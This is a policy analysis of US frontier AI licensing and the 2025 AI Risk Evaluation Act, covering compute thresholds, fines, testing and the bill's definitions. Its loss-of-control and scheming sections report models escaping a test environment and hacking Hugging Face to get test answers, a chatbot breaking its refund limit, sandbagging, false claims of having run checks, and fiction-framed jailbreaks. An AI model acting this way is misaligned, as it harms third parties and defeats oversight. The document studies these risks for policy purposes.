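This argument partly conflicts with their worry about concentration. If anyone can cheaply build a powerful model and ignore the law, the licensed companies don't have much of a monopoly. Both problems could still occur together if honest small developers gave up while dishonest ones carried on.

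Openness can also make AI safer. Guha and colleagues pointed out that open access lets outsiders find faults, as it has in cybersecurity, and that licensing could make this harder. The comparison with cybersecurity is only partly convincing, because nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model. The developer of ordinary software can send users a fix, but someone who wants to misuse a model will not install one.

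A high threshold would protect most open projects. Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high risk AI models* reported that Sam Altman had told the Senate in May that open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" should be free to develop models. Falcon would probably have been exempt under such a rule. But a threshold would not help someone who wants to release a frontier model openly. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers should hold back a model's weights until release seemed safe enough, because they might need to withdraw the model quickly. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that the government should be able to stop people from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

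Blumenthal and Hawley seem to have shared some of this concern. They had written to Meta in June 2023 about the leak of one of its models and warned of misuse. Given this letter, their framework surprisingly did not mention open weights, though the senators would have lost some support by taking any position on the issue.

Later writers have tried to solve the enforcement problem with hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips that would need a cryptographic licence (a digital key) to carry out a very large training run. The key could expire, and a regulator could refuse to renew it for a developer that broke the rules. This would be far harder to ignore than a purely legal licence. But it would work only on chips that have the mechanism, and it would miss dangerous models once developers could train them without a very large run.

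### A standard to license against

In 2023 nobody had a test for whether a general-purpose model was safe, comparable to the test a driving examiner uses to judge a driver. CSET, the Georgetown technology policy centre, pointed out in response to the framework that regulators would first need to define safety, responsibility and harm.

Guha and colleagues explained why this is hard. Tests before release work best when they resemble how people will use a product, as a crash test resembles a real crash. A model like GPT-4 has no particular task, so a regulator cannot know which uses to test. The facial recognition software in the example above would be easier to assess, since a regulator could at least measure how often it matches the wrong person.

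Frequent model updates also complicate licensing, because a change can create new risks and a regulator must decide which changes need a new licence. The R Street Institute noted that companies were releasing some updates weekly or even daily, and predicted that many audits would be out of date before they were finished. It also argued that auditing an algorithm is subjective, because people disagree about how to balance privacy, accuracy, safety and other values.

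The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already had to deal with updates to AI products. According to Guha and colleagues, it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, and had begun to let manufacturers describe some future changes in their original application. But these devices have narrow purposes. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that simply copying drug approval would work for frontier models, partly because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are so uncertain.

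Anderljung and colleagues agreed that good tests did not yet exist, but they did suggest how a regulator might use the results:

| Result of the risk assessment | What the developer could do |
| --- | --- |
| No severe risk | Release the model without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Release it with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
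| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | Keep it off the market, and perhaps delete it |

Their example of the last group was an assistant that could design a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic like COVID and order its manufacture. This classification would have given the senators clear grounds for refusing a licence. For updates, the authors suggested a short risk assessment before every large change and another about every three months.

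Almost a year after the framework, Salvador (2024) wrote in *Certified Safe* that nobody had yet published a comprehensive plan for approving frontier models and assessed whether it would work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed phasing in requirements. Companies would first notify the government before training a frontier model. Later they would have to make a structured case that the training was acceptably safe, and eventually they might need approval. This seems more sensible than requiring a licence at once, because regulators could learn from the early cases, but it would provide little protection if dangerous models arrived before the stricter requirements.

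*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the June 2026 executive order told national security agencies to build a benchmark for one danger, the hacking abilities of AI models. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check its quality. In November, the technology analyst Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI rules, was still asking who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, 2026).

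### An agency with the skills

The R Street Institute saw no need for a new agency because the federal government already had more than 430 departments, many of which were considering AI in their own fields. It argued that a transport regulator knows more about the risks of driverless cars than a general AI regulator would, and that an agency responsible for every use of AI would be a "shadow legislator" regulating the whole economy.

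This objection is fair against a regulator for all AI but weaker against a licence for a few frontier models, because no transport or drug regulator has a reason to check whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon. The senators proposed one body to oversee both general-purpose models and high-risk uses, which made it easier to criticise.

Skilled staff would be hard to find in either case. Guha and colleagues doubted that the government could hire and keep enough technical experts, and *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) warned that gaps in tools and expertise could make AI rules counterproductive. Anderljung and colleagues linked the shortage to regulatory capture, since a regulator that knows much less than the companies has to rely on what they tell it. They wanted the government to invest in expertise, which takes time to build.

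A licensing body would also need to work quickly. Guha and colleagues reported that the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018. That was much faster than in the late 1980s, but researchers thought some of the improvement might have come from accepting weaker evidence. A ten-month wait would use up much of a frontier model's commercial life. Mark and Scher thought slow administrative procedure was the largest legal obstacle to AI licensing. They also argued that Congress would have to create the power by statute, because courts do not let agencies use vague older laws to claim authority over major questions.

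Some critics of licensing liked other parts of the framework. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a short version of the paper by Guha and colleagues, recommended adverse event reports and outside audits under government supervision, which would let the government learn about risks without hiring many more staff. The framework included versions of both, although the regulator would carry out its audits. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it applied only to the largest models. The senators would probably have faced less opposition if they had dropped the licence and kept much of the rest.

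### Free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak, known as prior restraints. The R Street Institute raised this problem in 2023, arguing that if computer code is speech, then so are algorithms.

In the best-known precedent, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence to publish his encryption program. Mark and Scher recount that a district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. By their reading, the judges in the later appeal did not extend this protection to object code, the version of a program written for a machine. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not a binding precedent.

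From this they concluded that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as a message. They expected courts to allow a licence requirement for releasing models but to be much stricter if the government tried to classify AI research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents this work as a starting point, and no court has settled the question.

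Courts tend to accept permit schemes when officials must follow clear criteria and decide quickly, and a judge can review the decision. The framework has none of these safeguards. Its lack of grounds for refusal is therefore a constitutional weakness as well as a practical one, though Congress could fix it fairly easily.

A separate issue is whether the First Amendment protects the output of AI models. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argued that the public has a constitutional right to receive what chatbots produce. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, compared AI to the printing press and the camera. Thayer (2026) disagreed in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, arguing that recent Supreme Court decisions had weakened the companies' case, especially against rules to protect children,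 and that a chatbot is more like an interactive service than a public square.

These arguments apply less to the licence than to other parts of the framework. Testing a model's hacking abilities does not restrict anyone's opinions, but a ban on AI-generated "election interference" might, depending on how Congress defined the term. The disclosure rules could also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, described California's rules as an early test of this limit.

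### Licensing without a statute, 2026

The debate changed in 2026, when the Trump administration began controlling the release of frontier models without a licensing law. Its June executive order set up a voluntary scheme and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days later, which removed them from public access.

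OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It previewed the model on 26 June, and by 8 July the administration had reportedly approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called this a "de facto" licensing system because companies had seen what could happen if they refused to cooperate.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted export controls to keep advanced models from foreign adversaries, and a separate licence with published conditions for domestic companies. The administration used export controls for both purposes. It acted much faster than critics of licensing had expected of a regulator, but without an independent body or public rules.

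Adam Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, saw political favouritism as the main danger. An administration could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He worried that a president would use the regulator to control companies, whereas the critics of 2023 had mostly worried about regulatory capture by industry. An independent body would reduce this risk only if the president could not easily direct or replace its leaders, and the senators had not said who would appoint them.

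Conner wanted the government to keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but he wanted Congress to make it temporary, require public disclosure and let companies challenge a decision in court. In October, Conner (2026) noted in a second article, *The Many Open Questions*, that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

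## The 2025 bill, provision by provision

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act settles most of what the 2023 framework left open: the threshold for coverage, the penalties, the agency in charge and the treatment of open-weight models. It does not create a licensing system, so it sets no grounds for refusing a licence. Instead, it would require developers of the largest models to let the Department of Energy test them, and Congress would then decide how to respond to the results.

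S. 2938 is short. Most of it defines terms and describes the testing programme, with half a page of duties and penalties in between. It has no provisions on the subjects of the framework's other four parts (liability, export controls, public disclosure and consumer protection) and no clause overriding state AI laws.

### How the sponsors presented it

Both senators described the bill mainly as a way to learn about AI's dangers. In the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley complained that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". He said Congress should not sacrifice national security, civil liberties or labour protections to the technology, and he promised "common-sense testing and oversight". Blumenthal said that companies had rushed out unsafe products that "often lack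 basic due diligence and testing", and that he wanted a federal body to watch for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

Neither statement mentioned licensing or superintelligence, although both appear in the bill. They did mention workers, who had no section in the framework.

The sponsors also sent Axios a description contrasting their bill with proposals that took "a hands-off approach to AI". The Trump administration was then warning that regulation could slow American companies. Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the bill as "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*.

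The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on the committee, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

### The 10²⁶ threshold

The bill would apply to any "advanced artificial intelligence system", which it defines as an AI system trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used the same threshold to determine which developers had to report to the government. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ (*Beyond Training*, 2026). California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶, but Brookings notes that it adds a revenue threshold of $500 million. The bill has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained a single system above the threshold would be treated the same as Google.

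The rule of thumb for language models (training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens) gives a rough idea of what the threshold means. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is a little over a third of the threshold, so the bill would not cover it. A model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would be covered:

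6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶

Meta could also have crossed the line without making its model any bigger, by training it on about 41 trillion tokens.

However, many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion of them per token, its training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and its developer would have no duties under the bill.

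Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the training compute of well-known models. Its figures put some leading models of 2025 on each side of the line:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | No |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Perhaps; the plausible range is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
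| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Outsiders often have to estimate these numbers. In its main database, Epoch AI treats an estimate as "confident" if it is right to within a factor of three, and an error of that size would be enough to move either GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4 across the threshold. Developers know their own figures, but the bill has no registration requirement, so a company that crossed the threshold would not have to announce it, and the department would have to ask or find out for itself.

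A newer flagship model is not necessarily larger. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reported that OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the long first stage, when a model learns from a huge body of text. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is about right, GPT-5's pretraining alone would have fallen below the threshold. The bill doesn't distinguish between stages, so later training would presumably count too, and it might bring the total above the threshold.

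### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) lists Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in the institute's data to pass 10²⁶. The paper projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The range is wide, but the projection suggests that the bill would now cover dozens of models, not hundreds.

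The projection includes only notable models that their developers have announced, and it treats a model and its later variants as one. The bill has no such rule, so it could cover more systems than projected.

The number of models above the threshold will certainly grow if the trend continues. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer would go from the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B to the threshold in about seven months. The 2025 projection had more than 200 models above the threshold by the start of 2030, well within the bill's seven-year programme. By then, the rule might have expanded from a few giant companies to many ordinary ones.

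The Energy Secretary could respond by proposing a new definition, which need not be based on training compute. But it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which must pass both chambers and go to the president. This applies whether the Secretary wants to spare small developers or to include smaller models that have become dangerous. The Center for AI Policy had wanted the 2023 framework's oversight body to make such adjustments itself. Under the bill, the threshold would probably remain unchanged for years, because the Secretary would need the votes that Blumenthal and Hawley have struggled to get.

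### Who counts as a developer

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. OpenAI or xAI would clearly qualify. A company that retrains an open-weight model for, say, legal work might also qualify if the model's original training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill does not define "substantially". Taken literally, "codes" could even include an individual engineer, though the department seems very unlikely to fine one.

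The definition also covers someone who takes steps to start a training run, which is relevant to a criticism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) strongly supports the bill but criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

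MIRI is right that nothing in the bill automatically requires disclosure at those points. But a developer's duties do not depend on releasing anything, so the Secretary could probably request information about a model used only in-house. Requests during training are more doubtful. The definition of a developer applies from the start of a training run, but an advanced system is defined as one that "was trained", which suggests a finished product.

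### What developers would have to do

A covered developer would have two duties. It would have to participate in the programme, and it would have to give the Secretary, on request, the materials and information needed to carry it out. These could include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data the developer trained it on
- the model's weights
- the interface or other software through which it runs
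- details of its training and architecture

The weights are probably the most sensitive item, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Companies also guard their training data closely, partly because they fear copyright claims. The bill has no rules on how the department should store any of this, though much of the programme would be classified.

No one may deploy an advanced system before meeting both duties. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise provide access to the system outside the developer's custody, and the definition expressly includes open-source releases. A company could therefore publish a model's weights only after complying.

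The bill has no transition period. It gives the Secretary 90 days to set up the programme, but the duties and the ban would apply from the day it became law. On a strict reading, developers could not release new models until the programme existed, because they could not participate in it before then. The senators presumably did not intend a 90-day freeze, and they could fix this with one sentence.

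### No pass mark

A developer could comply fully with the bill and still release a model that had performed very poorly in the tests. The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer has taken part and handed over what the Secretary asked for. The bill sets no minimum score and gives the Secretary no power to refuse or withdraw permission.

If the department's testers found that a new model gave workable instructions for making a nerve agent nine times out of ten, the programme would have to give the developer a formal report identifying the risk, and would also develop recommendations for containing it. The developer could release the model the same day it received the report without violating the bill. It might face lawsuits, or export controls like those the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in 2026, but only under other laws.

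Some journalists described the bill as much stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that the bill would keep a model off the market until it met "required safety criteria", and referred to fines for operating "without government clearance". The bill sets no safety criteria and requires no clearance. FedScoop came closer to the text, writing that systems would be sidelined until developers had demonstrated compliance, but a hurried reader could take this to mean that a system has to be safe. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that developers would have to submit models for testing before release. Hawley's office said more modestly that developers would submit "product information" before deployment.

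Part of the confusion comes from the word "participate", which the bill does not define. An ambitious Secretary could argue that a developer has not participated until the testers have finished, and could then delay a release by testing slowly or repeatedly asking for more information. The developer could reply that it has already handed everything over, and that the bill requires the programme to "offer" testing, which sounds like a service. If the courts accepted the Secretary's view, the department could delay a model but still couldn't reject it.

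Chemical Facility Security News acknowledged in its *Review* (2025) that the department would get no formal regulatory powers. The blog still called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because of the compulsory disclosure and the fines, and expected it to turn into active regulation. The bill's text supports that expectation, since its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence so that "regulatory decisions are made on the basis of empirical testing".

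The 2025 bill would collect measurements first and leave the standard for later, which addresses the 2023 objection that nobody had a standard to license against. The drawback is that a dangerous model could reach the public while the government was still learning. By contrast, the draft of a separate AI bill that senators were negotiating in 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

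### The fine

Violators would be fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill states no maximum, though the Constitution's ban on excessive fines would presumably limit the total. The fine applies to refusing to participate as well as to deploying a system unlawfully, so a company that kept its model in-house would still be fined if it ignored the department's requests.

The bill's minimum penalty of $1 million per day is severe by the standards of state law. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for violations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

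But the minimum penalty is small for the largest developers. Thirty days in violation would cost $30 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $30 million about every seven hours. If a month's head start on a rival were worth more than $30 million, a developer might rationally pay the minimum and release its model anyway.

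The minimum fine would hurt a smaller company much more. For a firm with annual revenue of $500 million, California's threshold, 30 days at the minimum would take 6 per cent of a year's revenue, and a full year would take 73 per cent. For a very large company, the risk depends on how far above the minimum the fine could go. The bill does not specify who would decide that, what they should consider, or whether a company with three unlawful models would pay once or three times.

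### What the programme would do

The testing programme would be part of the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that maintain the country's nuclear weapons. Its first task would be to offer standardised, classified tests and collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".

The bill would require tests at least as tough as the attacks a model is likely to face in the real world. It mentions *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model past its own safeguards, for instance by telling it that a request for bomb-making instructions is part of a novel. It also calls for *red teams*, groups of experts who act as attackers, with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors".

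The department would also arrange independent assessments by third parties and "blind model evaluations", but only "to the extent feasible". The bill doesn't explain who would be blind to what. It may mean that testers would not know whose model they were testing, which would make it harder for them to favour a company.

Each participating developer would get a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identified. The programme would develop containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks, but only as recommendations. It would also use its data to help write standards and regulatory options.

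The public would learn less than the sponsors suggested. Hawley said the bill would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, and Blumenthal spoke of informing the public. But the bill requires reports only to developers and to Congress, and both the government's tests and the outside assessments would be classified. The 2023 framework had included a public database of models and failures. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for getting a model to help with a weapon, but the bill does not require even a public summary. The Secretary's yearly plan for Congress could serve as one if the department left out the classified parts.

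### What counts as an adverse incident

The definition of an *adverse AI incident* determines what the testers would look for. It covers an incident involving any of the following, or an attempt at one:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist group or other enemy of the government will use the system as a weapon
- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
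- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behaviour

The fourth item is harder to test than the others. A red team can try to make a model attack a simulated power grid and record how often it succeeds. It can also measure how well a model does an accountant's work. But whether accountants then lose their jobs depends on prices, employers and the rest of the economy, which a laboratory test doesn't include. The wording is also ambiguous, because "and" could mean that an incident must damage civil liberties, competition and labour markets all at once. The senators' public statements treat these as separate dangers, which makes more sense.

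An incident alone would not lead to a fine, a recall or even a duty to report it. The broad definitions are therefore less alarming for companies than they would be in a law that banned the behaviour. But their breadth would matter a good deal to the testers, who would have to estimate the likelihood of an incident for each system.

### Loss of control, tested on a shop's chatbot

The bill's definition of "loss of control" has seven parts, and a system needs to meet only one of them. The term ordinarily suggests an AI system that people can no longer stop.

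A shop might use a covered model to answer customers' questions, with instructions to discuss only orders and never promise a refund of more than $50. After a long conversation, the model promises a customer an $80 refund and then helps with their child's homework. The manager notices the next day, cancels the refund and rewrites the instructions.

In a much more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. Semafor identified the victim as Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and reported that the models were trying to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills.

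| The system ... | The shop's chatbot | OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| acts contrary to its instructions or programming | Yes | Unclear. Nobody told them to attack, but this is different from telling them not to. |
| deviates from rules that people have set | Yes, it broke the refund limit | Yes, if staying inside the test environment was a rule |
| changes its rules or safety constraints without permission | No, it ignored the limit but did not change it | Unclear. They got around a constraint, perhaps without altering it. |
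| operates beyond its intended scope | Yes, it did homework | Yes |
| pursues goals its designers did not intend | Probably not | Arguably, since they went after the answers instead of solving the problems |
| subverts oversight or shutdown | No | Arguably, since the test environment was a form of oversight |
| otherwise behaves unpredictably, "so as to be harmful to humanity" | No | Probably not, as the attack was on one company |

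The chatbot clearly meets three parts of the definition, although it did no lasting harm. The attack on Hugging Face meets at least three only if several debatable parts are counted. Both are loss-of-control scenarios, and therefore adverse AI incidents, and the bill does not rank one above the other.

A court would probably take the first six parts of the definition as written, since each makes sense without requiring that the behaviour be harmful to humanity. A lawyer could still argue for a narrower reading, because the word "otherwise" in the last part may imply that the first six also concern such behaviour.

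Since every chatbot sometimes disobeys its instructions, every model's likelihood of an adverse incident would be close to 100 per cent. The department would need its own scale of severity to tell Congress anything useful. Blumenthal and Hawley were clearly concerned with serious cases. In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Solender reported, they pointed to "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites.

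### Scheming and superintelligence

The bill defines *scheming* as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are a system that hides its true abilities and objectives, and one that tries to subvert the mechanisms for overseeing it or shutting it down. The definition would cover a model that deliberately did badly in a test to seem harmless, but not one that lied to a member of the public, unless that person was also operating it.

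This definition is narrower than the one for loss of control, but harder to apply because it seems to require a purpose. Suppose a programming assistant tells an engineer that it ran a set of checks when it did not. It may have made the claim to get credit for work it skipped, or it may have produced a plausible sentence that happened to be false. The engineer sees the same words in both cases, so testers would need other evidence, such as whether the false claims became more common when the model had something to gain.

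The bill's definition of *artificial superintelligence* has three parts, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does. It must be able to:

- work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives
- match or exceed human thinking across most domains or tasks
- potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control

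People usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than humans at almost everything. The bill's definition only requires AI to match humans, along with autonomy and a capacity for self-modification. Apart from those two additions, it is close to what Sam Altman called artificial general intelligence in 2023. The third part of the definition is also quite easy to meet because it includes the words "potentially" and "plausibly". The Secretary could therefore conclude that superintelligence was near long before most researchers would use the term.

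The programme would have to assess whether the systems it tested could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, and its conclusions would affect what the department told Congress. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization", meaning a government takeover of a company or its technology. MIRI praised this as a sign that the senators took the danger seriously. The bill would not authorise the department to seize anything, and Congress would have to pass another law before any nationalisation.

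### The plan and the deadlines

Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The plan would include the test results, with any signs that models could copy themselves or automate AI development. It would also include proposals for continuously monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing, and for updating the rules as developers learned to train better models with less computing power. The Secretary would also have to suggest any new office, agency or funding that the permanent system might need. Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that the bill provides no new money.

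The licence from the 2023 framework reappears in this plan. The Secretary "shall" recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures based on the test results. Read strictly, this wording would oblige the Secretary to recommend some form of licensing even if the tests suggested none was necessary. In practice, a Secretary who disliked the idea could recommend a very light version, or explain why the evidence did not support one. Blumenthal and Hawley had moved licensing from the start of the process to a possible later stage.

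The table shows the timetable if the bill had become law on 1 January 2026.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The duties, the ban and the fines apply | No delay stated | 1 January 2026 |
| The Secretary sets up the programme | 90 days | 1 April 2026 |
| The Secretary sends Congress the plan | 360 days | 27 December 2026 |
| The Secretary updates the plan | At least once a year | By the end of 2027, then yearly |
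| The programme ends unless Congress renews it | 7 years | 1 January 2033 |

If the department used all of its first 90 days, it would have nine months to hire testers, examine the models and write the plan. The first edition would probably have to rely on tests of only a few systems. The yearly updates could correct its mistakes, but by then Congress might have acted on the first edition or lost interest.

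The expiry date applies only to the programme. The duty to participate, the ban on deployment and the daily fine have no end date, so if Congress let the programme lapse, developers would still be legally required to take part in a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the duty as having ended too, but it would be better for Congress to fix the wording than to leave developers uncertain.

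## Would compulsory testing work?

The 2025 bill keeps only a few of the subjects in the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), but it is much more specific about them.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Developers of "sophisticated" general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their use |
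| Which body is in charge? | A new, independent oversight body | The Department of Energy |
| What must developers do? | Register, and run four safety programmes to get a licence | Take part in government testing, and hand over code, data and weights on request |
| Can the government refuse a release? | Presumably, by refusing the licence, but on unstated grounds | Not because of test results, only if the developer has not complied |
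| Sanctions | Not specified | A fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Liability | Victims could sue, and Section 230 would not protect AI companies | Nothing |
| Transparency | Disclosure to users, data for researchers and a public database | Reports to developers and Congress, based on classified tests |
| Children | "Strict limits" on generative AI | Nothing |

Besides the licence, the senators dropped the independent regulator in favour of the Energy Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time. Their proposal no longer covers facial recognition and other high-risk uses unless the model behind them is very large. It also omits incident reports, which were one of the framework's four conditions for a licence.

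### Why the senators moved from a licence to testing

When they introduced the bill, both sponsors argued for testing in the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, but neither explained why they had left out the licence. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, mentioned the earlier framework in its report on the bill but did not explain the change either. In their September 2026 letter, the senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender. This is a reason for the government to do the testing, but it would support a licence equally well.

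Their motives can therefore only be inferred. The most likely motive is political. Republicans now controlled the Senate and the White House, and a testing programme was easier to defend to them than a new regulator that could refuse licences. Hawley, now the lead sponsor, had also been more doubtful about agencies than Blumenthal in 2023. The lack of an agreed safety standard may have been another reason.

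The missing liability section is easier to explain, because Hawley was pursuing liability in a separate bill. A day after introducing S. 2938, he and Dick Durbin proposed letting people sue over harm from AI as they would over a defective product, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025).

### The choice of the Department of Energy

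The Department of Energy is better suited to testing AI than its name suggests. It has 17 national laboratories with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a bill from July 2024. The department's nuclear weapons agency also has classified computers and data on strategic weapons.

Some tests would need these resources. If a model answers a question about building a nuclear warhead, a tester has to know the correct answer to judge how dangerous the reply is. Much of that knowledge is secret, so few people outside the department and its laboratories could judge the reply.

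The July 2024 bill had already proposed an AI risk evaluation programme in the department. The programme would have studied whether AI could reveal classified information, write malware, help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive its operators, or act on its own against people's intentions. The bill authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for the department's AI work as a whole and called for at least 500 new researchers.

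A smaller bill followed in September 2024. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, it authorised $300 million a year and provided only for a classification of AI risks and research on reducing them. Neither bill became law, and both were mainly about the government's own AI work. They would not have made companies submit their models before release. S. 2938 included that requirement but authorised no funding.

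The main alternative was the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models through voluntary agreements with companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) called CAISI "a far more natural home for model evaluations". The foundation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, was criticising a draft bill by Marsha Blackburn, but that draft included an Energy Department programme with the same name and much the same powers as the one in S. 2938.

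It argues that CAISI already works with both developers and the national laboratories, and belongs to the agency that writes technical standards. The Energy Department would have to duplicate this work. CAISI can also get specialised tests from outside. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October 2026 through a partnership with "CAISSI", apparently the centre's newer acronym.

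But the foundation likes CAISI partly because companies can refuse to cooperate with it, and it called voluntary testing a "healthy equilibrium". That judgement looked weaker by September 2026. The White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Congress could also give CAISI compulsory powers, so choosing the agency does not settle whether testing should be voluntary. CAISI should probably run the programme, with the national laboratories handling nuclear weapons and other classified subjects. Tests for hacking or scheming need AI engineers more than weapons physicists. Neither agency has much obvious expertise in civil liberties or labour markets, which the bill also covers.

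The Energy Department also has a stake in AI. The department's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes its Genesis Mission, a project to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI, as a way to secure American technological leadership. Officials with that goal may be reluctant to report that AI is dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of the department's predecessors, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

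### Theft, and accidents during testing

The bill would let the Secretary demand a model's weights. The Foundation for American Innovation describes these as billions of dollars' worth of research in a file that can fit on a thumb drive, and it does not trust the department to protect them. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence got into them in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City site that makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

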